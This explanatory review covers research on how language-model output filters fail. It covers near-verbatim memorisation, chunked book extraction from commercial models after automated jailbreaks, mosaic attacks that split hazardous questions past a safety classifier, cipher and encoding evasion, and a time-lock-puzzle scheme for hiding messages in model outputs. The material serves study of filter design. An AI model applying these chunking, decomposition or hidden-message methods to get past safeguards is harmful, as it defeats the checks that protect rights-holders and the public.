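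In October 2022, Tim Davis, a computer science professor at Texas A&M University, made a similar complaint about his own work. He wrote on Twitter that Copilot "emits large chunks of my copyrighted code" without attribution or the required licence. The code transposes a sparse matrix, swapping the rows and columns of a table that is mostly zeros. DevClass compared the two versions and found that even the explanatory comments matched closely.

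Davis had set Copilot to filter out public code, and another developer reproduced his result, according to Plagiarism Today's *The Ethical and Legal Challenges of GitHub Copilot*. Alex Graveley, the GitHub engineer who invented Copilot, replied that the code was "Similar, but different". He called it "really a tough problem" and welcomed "Scalable solutions".

Davis and Graveley could both be right, because a near-verbatim copy counts as different to a program that compares strings even though its original author still recognises it. Graveley's reply does not establish why the filter let this copy through. The changes may have broken up the match, or the index may not have contained the code.

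### How much an exact match misses

Since 2022, researchers have measured near-verbatim copying in larger models and with better methods. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely a model is to produce any close variant of a memorised passage. They gave a model 50 tokens of a source and compared its possible continuations with the next 50. They counted a continuation as a close variant if it could be turned into the original with at most five insertions, deletions or substitutions. They counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing such a variant.

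For OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, they found that 2.57% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data were extractable in this sense, compared with 1.42% when counting only exact copies. The same tests on newer Wikipedia text, which the model could not have seen, gave rates near zero, so coincidence explains very little of the difference.

The gap can be much wider for an individual passage. When prompted with a particular 50 tokens from *The Great Gatsby*, one version of Meta's Llama reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly 14% of the time, and exactly or nearly exactly at least 72% of the time. A filter that recognised only the exact 50-token continuation would stop at most one in five of those copies. A filter that looked for shorter matches would stop more.

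The problem was worse with larger models. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, Cooper and colleagues found 76 passages in the novel that could be extracted only if close variants counted. For the version with 70 billion weights, they found 1,606, and the model had no chance of producing the exact text of 1,289 of them under the sampling method used. Many of the differences were trivial, such as an extra space after a dash, so better normalisation would catch some of these copies.

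Exact matching also missed a large share of memorised passages in other measurements, though the share varied with the model and the text. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) used the BLEU threshold of 0.75 and found about three times as many memorised passages as exact matching did, including 7.2% of the passages from a collection of code. *Retracing the Past* (2025) allowed a few wrong tokens in 50 and compared the meaning of the matches with that of their sources. The similarity scores ranged from 96.4% to 99.7%, which suggests that the errors rarely changed a passage's meaning.

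Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, measured how close models come to remembering a passage. They took 7,000 passages from the training data of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. For each of the last ten tokens in a passage, they gave the model the correct text up to that point and checked whether its most probable next token was correct. The number of wrong tokens, k, ranges from zero, when the ending is fully memorised, to ten, when every token is wrong.

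The model got all ten tokens right for 10.5% of the passages and made one or two errors for another 18.7%. It reproduced code from GitHub much more often than other text, with more than 40% of endings fully correct.

Chen and Shokri describe the other 89.5% of passages as partially memorised, which is misleading. That figure includes every ending with at least one wrong token, even if all ten were wrong. A model can also guess several tokens in an ordinary sentence from grammar and context without having memorised it. The 18.7% is a better indication of near-memorised text, but it also includes some good guesses. Because the model received the correct text after each error, a low k does not show that it would have written a near-verbatim copy unaided.

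The researchers also tried to recover the exact endings. Their method compares the model's probabilities with those of a much smaller model and favours tokens to which the larger model assigns unusually high probabilities, a sign that the text may have been in its training data. On average across the types of text, this recovered between 5% and 9% of the endings with one error, depending on model size, and fewer than 1% of those with two. Models therefore hold more text than exact tests detect, but most of it was still hard to extract word for word.

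### Code that behaves the same but looks different

A model can also copy what a function does while completely rewriting its text. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They gave each model the opening of a function from its training data and let it write the rest. An AI coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten different inputs and compared the results.

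The researchers counted a function as functionally memorised if it met three conditions. The two versions had to behave identically on at least 80% of the inputs, their BLEU score had to be below 0.75, and a similar model with less exposure to the function had to fail the same test. The last condition was meant to exclude functions that any capable model would write the same way.

In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo-3, a newer open model with 32 billion weights, wrote a completely restructured version that had a BLEU score of only 0.26 but gave the same results as the original for 80% of the inputs. The comparison model's version matched the original's results on none of the inputs, so general programming skill is unlikely to explain OLMo-3's match.

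For this model, 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the dataset. For two older code models, the rate was 0.3% to 0.5%. Text similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that the behaviour test flagged. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may still be independent solutions, because the additional training could also have made the model better at programming.

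### What looser matching would catch

Specialists in detecting copied code divide copies into four types, from changed spacing to a complete rewrite. Meeus and colleagues use this classification, and most of the copies that got past Copilot's filter fit it. The table gives an example of each type and a comparison that could detect it.

| Type of copy | What changes | Example | Comparison that could detect it |
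|---|---|---|---|
| I | Spacing and comments | Quake function with added tabs | Remove spacing and comments first |
| II | Names of variables and functions | Quake function with French names | Replace every name with a placeholder |
| III | Some statements | Copilot's copies with small errors | Allow a limited number of differences |
| IV | The whole text, but not the behaviour | OLMo-3's city function | Run both versions, or have a model judge them |

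The Quake function with # symbols shows that even the first type can be awkward to handle. A filter that deleted every comment before comparing would delete the entire function, because each line had become a comment. To detect the copy, it would have to remove only the # symbols.

A filter can still catch the first two types by looking for an exact match after normalisation, but it has to measure similarity to catch the third. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes a general definition based on similarity, under which a passage counts as part of the training data if some training passage of the same length lies within a chosen distance of it. The paper argues that near-duplicates belong in the definition because the model has in effect been trained on their content.

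Someone still has to choose the distance and how to measure it, and reasonable choices give different answers. The 50-token passage with five replacements counts as a copy under the BLEU threshold of 0.75. To find near-duplicates in training data, Meeus and colleagues divided the number of five-token runs that two texts share by the number of distinct runs in the two texts combined, and set the threshold at 0.4. The altered passage and the original share 25 of 67 distinct runs, which gives 0.37, so the passage isn't a near-duplicate by this measure.

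Near-copies are also harder to search for than exact copies. A filter can't simply store every near-copy, because there are too many. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens substituted. Programs can instead compare compact summaries of two texts to estimate how many short runs of text they share. Meeus and colleagues searched for near-duplicates this way.

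Some methods compare meaning. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) uses distances between embeddings to find leaked training data that string comparisons overlook, as Meeus and colleagues report. For code, a language-model judge worked better than embeddings. The best judge detected 68% of the functions that behaved like the original while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At the same false-alarm rate, text measures detected between 26% and 29%.

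The judge had an easier task than a deployed filter would, because the researchers gave it the two functions to compare. A filter would first have to find the right candidate among billions of files. Running the code is more reliable but took two to five minutes per function, depending on the programming language, whereas Copilot allows 10 to 20 milliseconds for its entire search.

### When a reworded passage is still a copy

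Even if a filter could measure meaning instantly and accurately, its designers would still have to decide what to block. Two reporters covering the same football match will write articles with similar meanings without copying each other. Similar meaning is therefore weaker evidence of copying than a long identical passage, which is rarely a coincidence. Ippolito and colleagues concluded that the definition of copying must depend on the kind of text, and that models will keep producing styles that a filter's designers did not anticipate.

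A model can also copy a novel's events and characters without copying its sentences. In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) asked models to write original stories and checked them for this kind of copying from well-known novels. MemFree reduced word-for-word copying but left the copying of events and characters largely unchanged. In an influential 1930 ruling, an American court had refused to limit copyright to the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". To measure such copying, Chen and colleagues had to decide how many shared events were too many, and they set the limit at five.

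Some filter developers treat rewording as the solution. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, which uses a Bloom filter to find long quotations in a finished answer and then has a language model rewrite them. It ignores differences in spacing, punctuation and capitals, and repeats the process until no quotation exceeds a set length. If it fails after several attempts, it can refuse to answer. In tests on two sets of news articles, the longest overlap with the original continuation fell from 542 characters to 54 in one set and from 314 to 50 in the other. MemFree left overlaps of 73 and 164 characters.

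BloomScrub guarantees only that long verbatim quotations are gone, and it is designed to keep the information in them. That suits a publisher who objects to a model copying an article's wording but has no claim over its facts. It would not help a person whose medical history a model had memorised, because a paraphrase would reveal the same diagnosis.

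## Content delivered in pieces

Copied text or code can also get past a filter unchanged if the model splits it across several outputs, each too short to count as a match. This technique, called chunking, works against any filter that has a minimum match length and doesn't keep track of earlier outputs.

### A 600-character function in five parts

Suppose a model has memorised a 600-character function from public code, and a filter blocks any output that shares at least 150 consecutive characters with public code. If the model writes the whole function at once, the filter blocks it. If the user asks for five parts of 120 characters each, no part contains a long enough match, so the filter lets all five through. The user can then join them into an exact copy.

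The filter checks each output on its own, so it treats a 120-character part the same way whether the user wanted only those few lines or already has the other four parts. Comparing the texts more carefully would not help, because the filter could block that part only by blocking the same 120 characters for everyone.

Lowering the threshold only increases the number of parts a user needs. Getting L characters past a threshold of T takes L/(T − 1) parts, rounded up. The 600-character function takes five parts at a threshold of 150, seven at 100 and 13 at 50. A threshold of 50 characters would block many ordinary lines of code, and a patient user could still collect the function.

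### The open file as a memory

Copilot's filter checks each suggestion together with about 150 characters of the surrounding code, which can include code Copilot has already supplied. In the example, the first 120 characters go into an empty file without a match. When Copilot offers the next 120, the filter joins them to the code already there, finds a match of 240 characters, and blocks the suggestion, so the programmer gets only a fifth of the function. Smaller suggestions would make little difference, because the filter would still stop the copy once the total reached 150 characters.

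This memory lasts only while the earlier parts stay unchanged and close to the new suggestion. It fails if the programmer writes 150 characters of original code before asking for the second part, or puts the parts into separate files, which programmers often do to keep a project tidy.

A chat answer has no surrounding file, so a filter would have to check it together with earlier answers in the conversation. Developers who use Microsoft's protected-material service choose what it checks, so they could submit several answers as one text.

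### Whole books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed how much text a model can deliver in pieces. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models with their normal safeguards in place: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. Eleven of the books were still under copyright in the United States.

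*How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured 200 books and found that memorisation varied enormously between books and models. Ahmed and colleagues used an earlier version of that study to choose their thirteen books and mostly picked ones that Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised heavily, so the thirteen were not typical.

In the first of the test's two stages, the researchers gave a model a few words from the opening of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after an automated jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the jailbreak took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

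If the continuation roughly matched the book, the researchers moved to the second stage and repeatedly asked the model to continue. They supplied no more of the book, so the model produced all the later text.

### Near-verbatim recall

The researchers joined each model's answers into one long text and measured how much of the book it contained. A program found runs of words that were identical in the two texts and in the same order, then processed them in four steps:

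1. It merged runs separated by no more than two words.
2. It discarded any result shorter than 20 words.
3. It merged the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words.
4. It discarded any block shorter than 100 words.

Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words in the remaining blocks divided by the number of words in the book. In one passage of *Frankenstein*, the program merged six runs into a block of 141 matching words. The passage is 150 words long in the book, but the nine words in the gaps did not count.

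The program compares the joined text, so it catches copies that run across many answers. The measure is more likely to understate copying than to overstate it. It can miss passages that the model produced out of order, and it counts a repeated passage only once. Its 100-word minimum is well above the 38 words or so that researchers usually accept as evidence of memorisation.

The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

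| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

An appendix to the paper lists slightly lower recall for the same runs (92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%) without explanation. The difference is too small to affect the main finding. Even GPT-4.1's 4% amounts to about 3,200 words.

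Claude's copy cost $120, far more than the book, and the researchers acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate a novel. The Decoder, a technology news site, attributes the cost to the long contexts Claude had to process. The run used about 29 million input tokens to produce 118,000 output tokens, as expected if every request included all the earlier answers. If so, Anthropic's system repeatedly received the accumulated copy, and a filter that searched the whole conversation could have found a match thousands of words long.

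Most books yielded much less, with recall below 10% in 34 of the 45 runs that reached the second stage. Claude also produced nearly complete copies of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, and 70% of *The Hobbit*, but less than 1% of *Catch-22* and *The Da Vinci Code*. None of the four models got past the first stage with *The Duchess War*, a romance novel.

As a negative control, the researchers tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, months after the models' training data ended. No model continued its opening closely enough to reach the second stage. This result is good evidence that the models could not guess a book they had not seen. The control does not test whether hundreds of requests to continue could produce a false match, although matching 100 words by coincidence is extremely unlikely.

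The results do not show which model memorised the most or had the best safeguards. Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each model, jailbroke only two of them, and mostly reported the single run that extracted the most text. Gemini's recall for the same book varied considerably with the settings.

GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more of several books by restarting at each chapter and repeating requests that it had refused. In an informal test, they also extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT website, which they could not reliably do through OpenAI's API.

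### Why the models stopped

The length of each answer affected whether a model was stopped. Ahmed and colleagues had to set a different length limit for each model, and Claude refused some requests for longer answers but continued when the answers were shorter. A filter with a minimum match length would produce this pattern, but a model trained to refuse long quotations might too. The researchers could not see inside the systems to tell which explanation was right.

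Gemini provided the clearest evidence of an output filter. After a number of requests, it sometimes returned an empty response with a link to Google's documentation on preventing recitation. This matches a documented reason for stopping a response, which Google's interface labels RECITATION. The researchers found ways to make these stops less frequent, and the model still produced three-quarters of the Harry Potter book.

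Other models refused in words. Grok wrote 23 instalments of *1984* and then offered to continue in a way that "respects the source material". A message like this could come from the model or from a separate program that replaces the model's answer. The researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, such as apologies and mentions of copyright, and this method cannot distinguish between the two sources. Their claim that shorter answers evade "output filters" is therefore well supported for Gemini but less certain for Claude.

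### Responses and later evidence

The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface, though the researchers do not attribute this to their report. On 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. The paper describes no fixes by the companies, and its results may not apply to models they have released since.

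Other methods have also produced evidence of long copies. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that three models, after additional training on expanding plot summaries, reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in that training. The Decoder also mentions RECAP, a method that a Carnegie Mellon team used to reconstruct copyrighted text from several models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT that Ahmed and colleagues tested.

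In November 2026, Lemley and Cooper summarised the research cautiously, writing that it is possible to extract "some copyrighted works from some large language models". Cooper also worked on the book extraction study, so their summary does not independently confirm that study.

### Combining permitted answers

Joining the answers and looking for a match works only if there is an original to compare them with. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that users can assemble forbidden content from answers that a filter would rightly permit.

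Their argument treats a forbidden text, w, as a set of parts, e₁ to eₙ, and a structure, S, that combines them:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

A user who knows how the content is structured can request each part in a separate conversation and put the parts together afterwards. If every part is acceptable on its own, the filter can check each one correctly and still fail to block the whole. Glukhov and colleagues call such requests "Mosaic Prompts". Their main example is a malicious program built from functions that each have legitimate uses. They note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, in which several robots each perform a harmless act and together poison someone.

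A stricter filter would not solve the problem unless it also blocked the harmless parts. In the extreme case, this is true of any text, because all text is made of letters and no useful filter could block individual letters.

### How much the user must already know

The example of letters also shows the main weakness in the argument. A user who requests the right letters in the right order must already know the text, so the model has told them nothing. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a mosaic attack requires a user who knows both the structure and which parts to ask for, and they recommend assessing the practical risk case by case.

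Copying a book requires almost no such knowledge. The user needs a few words from the opening, and the parts follow the order of the story. Using chunking, the researchers obtained nearly all of a novel after supplying only part of its first page.

A malicious program falls somewhere between these extremes. The user has to know which functions it needs, connect them, and recognise when one of them does not work. An experienced programmer might manage this but gain little except time, while a beginner would gain more but might not know what to request. However, as Glukhov and colleagues point out, the user may also be able to ask the model how the parts fit together. In that case, the need for prior knowledge offers much less protection.

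### Measuring leakage across several answers

Several of the same researchers later developed a way to measure how much a set of answers adds to what the user already knew. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, replaced the human user with a small language model and gave it multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge. They recorded the probability that this model, the attacker, assigned to the correct answer before and after it questioned a larger model. They defined "impermissible information leakage" as:

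leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's belief grew. Multiplying by p_after gives more weight to cases in which the attacker ends up confident. For example, a rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first scores 1.98 and the second only 0.02. An attacker that was already 90% sure and becomes 95% sure scores just 0.05, because it learned little.

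The researchers used biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had flagged as unsafe. The same classifier checked every prompt and answer during the test. In one method, the attacker broke the forbidden question into harmless-looking ones, asked the larger model those, and used the replies to answer the original. In the other, it tried to jailbreak the larger model into answering directly.

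Breaking up the question leaked more information than the jailbreak in every comparison. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak. A rise in the attacker's confidence from 25% to 81% would score about 0.95, and a rise from 25% to 55% about 0.43. On the chemistry questions, the averages were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With Llama 8B as the attacker, the averages were 0.59 and 0.28 for biology and 0.38 and 0.16 for chemistry, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

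The classifier also flagged the harmless-looking questions less often than the jailbreak. An attack typically involved six exchanges, and the questions triggered an average of 0.03 to 0.34 flags per attack, compared with 0.13 to 2.07 for the jailbreak.

These results support the central claim of the mosaic argument, since the attacker worked out both the parts and how to combine them. They are weaker evidence about real harm, because answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project, and the small attackers had more to learn than an expert would. Some of the gain may also have come from the attacker's own reasoning, because the starting probability was the attacker's estimate before it broke the question down.

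Glukhov and colleagues also worked out what a provider must do to guarantee a limit on leakage. If each answer can leak at most ε on average, and the answers are independent in the sense their proof requires, k answers can leak at most kε. To limit the total, the provider must therefore allow less leakage per answer as the number of questions grows. It must also assume the worst about what the user already knows, because it cannot observe this.

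A provider can enforce the limit by withholding answers at random. Suppose a single answer could leak up to 1 unit, and the provider wants to keep the total from six questions to 1 unit. Each question may leak only one-sixth of a unit on average, so the system can answer only one time in six. Honest users asking the same questions would also lose five out of six answers.

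## Encoded output and the limits of reading output alone

A model can also deliver an entire forbidden text in a single answer if it encodes the text in a form that the filter does not recognise. Encoding means rewriting content by a rule that the recipient can reverse. For example, moving every letter one place along the alphabet turns "once upon a time" into "podf vqpo b ujnf". The two strings share no words, but anyone who knows the rule can recover the exact original, which is not possible from a paraphrase.

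The simplest encodings change only the spacing or letter case, or add a symbol to each line, as in the tests that got the Quake function past Copilot. People can read the result with almost no decoding. Standard formats such as base64, which represents any data as a string of ordinary characters, look meaningless to a person, but any computer can reverse them. Translation is a less exact encoding, because translating a passage back restores its meaning but rarely its exact words. The hardest encodings to detect are ciphers with a secret key, which nobody can read without the key.

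### Undoing the rule before comparing

The natural defence is to normalise the output before checking it. Normalisation can undo any encoding rule the filter's designer anticipates, not just changes of spacing and letter case. For example, there are only 25 ways to shift the alphabet, so a filter can undo each in turn and look up the results.

If the user scrambles the alphabet instead, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders, far too many to try. A program can often break such a cipher by counting letters, since some letters are much more common than others, but this takes longer than a lookup and works poorly on short passages.

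Every added rule also takes time to check. Checking a text and its 25 shifted versions takes 26 lookups instead of one. If users can combine rules, ten optional rules produce 1,024 combinations.

More lookups also mean more false matches. If a Bloom filter wrongly reports a match 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false match in 26 independent lookups is 23%. A larger Bloom filter would reduce that risk, but normalisation can also cause false matches because it discards differences that may matter. If a filter replaces every variable name with the same placeholder, a loop that adds up prices and a loop that adds up temperatures can become identical.

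### Lyrics that sound the same

Outside code, the differences that a filter should ignore can be harder to define. Suno, a service that generates songs from lyrics, rejects lyrics that match copyrighted songs. In *Bob's Confetti*, Roh, Novack and colleagues (2025) tested whether words that only sound like the originals would pass this check and still produce the original music. In their version of an Eminem song, for example, "mom's spaghetti" becomes "Bob's confetti".

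Suno's filter checks the lyrics a user submits, not the finished audio, so it is an input filter. It has the same weakness as an output filter that compares strings, because different words can sound the same.

The researchers had a language model write replacement lyrics and scored them on seven measures of similarity in sound, including rhyme, stress and number of syllables. They submitted high-scoring versions of 11 English and Korean songs to Suno. Another AI model then rated how closely each result resembled the original recording, on a scale from 0 to 1.

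The sound-alike lyrics scored 0.91 on average for melody, rhythm and harmony, compared with 0.42 for paraphrases that kept the meaning but not the sound, and 0.14 for random words. However, the scores for the 11 individual songs average only 0.76 across the same three measures, and their melody scores ranged from 0.43 for Sabrina Carpenter's "Espresso" to 0.93 for PSY's "Gentleman". The 0.91 average therefore probably describes only some of the songs.

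The comparison groups were also small, with eight paraphrased songs and six random ones. Lyrics that sounded more like the originals did not reliably produce more similar music; the correlations were weak and not statistically significant. The study still shows that changing the words can get a song past the check without removing its resemblance to the original.

Some songs needed no disguise because Suno did not flag exact lyrics in Mandarin or Cantonese. A song by the Hong Kong band Beyond came out with a melody score of 0.99. This is a gap in the filter's coverage, like the code missing from other products' indexes.

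Roh and colleagues also tried converting lyrics into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, before comparing them. With three examples in each group, disguised lyrics averaged 0.95 similarity to the originals, acceptable lyrics with some resemblance averaged 0.65, and unrelated lyrics averaged 0.32. But the disguised versions of some songs in the main test averaged only 0.73, so a threshold low enough to catch them would risk blocking acceptable songs too.

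Roh and colleagues had hoped to separate the two groups by also checking meaning, because they expected disguised lyrics to sound like the original but mean something else. The check failed because the disguised lyrics kept the original sentence structure and many of the small words. On a standard measure of meaning, they were slightly closer to the originals than the acceptable lyrics were (0.84 against 0.80). The researchers suggest comparing the finished audio with protected recordings instead, which would be a true output filter, but they did not test this.

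### A proof that the filter must allow everything or nothing

Glukhov and colleagues, who also made the mosaic argument about combining harmless parts, proved that if two conditions hold, a filter that reads only the output cannot cover every encoding, no matter how many rules are added.

Consider all texts up to some maximum length, and let P be the set of texts that the filter should permit. The two conditions are:

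- **Invariance.** If a text x is forbidden, then so is g(x), its encoded form, whenever the recipient knows how to reverse the rule g. Instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous in cipher to someone who has the key.
- **Capability.** The model can apply any reversible rule that a user describes.

The theorem concludes that P must contain either every text or none.

To see why, suppose that P contains a text a but not a text b. Let g be the rule that swaps a and b and leaves every other text alone. Applying g twice restores the original, so g is reversible. A user can tell the model to apply g, so that it writes a when it would have written b. A filter that receives a cannot determine whether it is the original text or an encoding of b. Since the user may know how to reverse g, invariance requires the filter to treat a as forbidden, which contradicts the assumption that a is permitted.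 The published proof swaps two groups of texts of equal size, but a single pair is enough.

The proof is valid, but it depends on rules that no real user could exploit. Suppose *a* is a pancake recipe and *b* is instructions for a weapon. To describe the swap, the user must supply both texts, and so must already have the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually don't know in advance which outputs are permitted. They expect attackers to use general rules, such as encryption, that work on any text.

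Ordinary encryption produces strings that look random, so a filter can stop them by blocking unreadable output. This would also block some legitimate output, such as image data or the long codes that programmers use to check files for errors. That is a real drawback, but a much smaller one than blocking everything.

The capability condition was also unrealistic for many models in 2023 because they made mistakes when they transformed text. Glukhov and colleagues noted that a model connected to a tool for running code could meet the condition. Such a model can have a program apply the rule exactly.

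More importantly, the theorem does not cover a monitor that sees the prompt. The model has to learn the encoding rule somehow, and the user may state it in the prompt. In that case, an exchange classifier, which judges the output together with its prompt, has the information needed to decode the answer. The user could try to hide the rule by writing it as a complicated program. Glukhov and colleagues address this with a separate argument about whether a filter can predict what a program will do.

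### Why no filter can predict every program

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

A program that carries out a long calculation and then deletes the user's files is harmful only if the calculation finishes. A filter that blocked all harmful programs and no others would therefore have to determine whether such calculations finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

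*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies this to filters on language models. If a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. An algorithm can check for a list of banned phrases, but none can decide whether an arbitrary program would ever perform a harmful action, so any filter for that policy must misjudge infinitely many outputs. If the policy instead bans only harmful actions within a program's first million steps, a filter can check for them by running the program for that many steps.

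Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real models, because their outputs have a maximum length. Only finitely many texts fit within any given length, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, and a filter that used the list would never be wrong. Glukhov and colleagues concede this. Amer and colleagues add that no single algorithm can construct such a filter for every length limit, so we can know that a perfect filter exists without knowing how to build it.

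The two papers reach opposite conclusions about bounded outputs without contradicting each other, because they define a forbidden text differently. Amer and colleagues treat the policy as a fixed set of texts and say that a perfect filter exists. Glukhov and colleagues prove that filtering is impossible when the policy depends on what the recipient can decode. Under that definition, the same pancake recipe may be harmless to one user and a coded message to another.

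A filter can make infinitely many errors and still work well in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one. It passes a finite list of permitted texts that covers nearly everything the model writes, and blocks the rest. The proof gives no practical way to compile the list. And if a real filter misses some forbidden outputs, a low average error rate is little evidence of how well it stops attackers, who look for the misses.

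### Messages that take too long to find

A filter may also be possible in principle but too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some cases no efficient filter can detect harmful output, even with access to the prompt and more computing power than the model has. A version appeared at a conference in 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

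Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The creator multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get a number n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is what remains after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n:

s = r^(2^t) mod n

The creator can compute the result faster by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone who doesn't know the primes must, as far as researchers know, carry out all t squarings one after another. Using more computers doesn't help, because each squaring depends on the result of the previous one.

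Ball and colleagues use these puzzles to construct a malicious language model. A language model uses random numbers to choose its tokens, and theirs replaces those numbers with an encrypted message locked by a time-lock puzzle. The replacement looks random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the model's answers look just like the original model's. Someone who knows the original model can recover the numbers from an answer, solve the puzzle and read the message. The output is ordinary prose, which answers the objection that a filter could block encrypted text on sight.

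The result rests on four assumptions:

- Nobody finds a fast way to solve the puzzles.
- The original model's answers vary enough to leave room for a hidden message, which a one-word answer would not.
- An adversary has built the model specially.
- Neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard that determines whether an answer is harmful, although both may have learned from examples of it.

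Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, point out that the third and fourth assumptions let the adversary construct a new standard of harm along with the new model, with a hidden channel between the two. An innocent-looking answer then counts as harmful because the new standard decodes the message inside it. Villa and colleagues argue that such a model already fails the more basic requirement of behaving as intended when nobody is attacking it.

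The proof still holds, but this criticism narrows its practical lesson. The theorem is most relevant when users or overseers cannot trust the model, and less relevant when a person asks an ordinary model to answer in code. The recipient must also do far more computation than the filter can, since a filter with enough time could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle would reduce the recipient's work but hide the message only from faster, weaker filters.

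Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filters that check only the prompt. This proof requires the filter to use substantially less computation than the model it guards, according to lecture notes from MIT (2026). The researchers admit that the models in their prompt-filter proofs behave in contrived ways, but they argue that contrived weaknesses can become real ones. Their example is a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that people had considered theoretical.

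### How much accuracy a model loses

These proofs describe worst cases and assume that the model can encode its answer without making the answer worse. In practice, a model often performs badly when the request or answer is disguised. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) calls this loss the "jailbreak tax" and defines it as the fraction of a model's normal accuracy lost under a jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lost under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the output. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, the model normally answered 74.2% correctly. It answered 32.3% correctly under one attack and 49% under the other, losing 56% and 34% of its normal accuracy. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the first attack left the model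 only slightly better than chance.

Because each attack combined two techniques, these figures do not show how much accuracy was lost to encoding alone. In both cases, a reader could decode the output without seeing the prompt, as with base64. Cunningham and colleagues found other attacks that replaced sensitive terms with innocent words, which sometimes made the output impossible to interpret without the prompt, but they did not report how much those attacks reduced accuracy. They also warned that the large difference in accuracy loss between the two measured attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

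Stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, on five sets of science questions in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score for each jailbreak, to estimate what a persistent attacker could obtain. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to think as long as possible. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on every test than the mid-range Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

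Much of the improvement came from reading ciphers better. Zhu and colleagues reviewed answers to the GPQA questions and found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and that successful decoding correlated with correct answers. The 7.7% average probably understates how much the harder ciphers reduced performance, because it includes jailbreaks without a cipher, which barely affected the stronger models.

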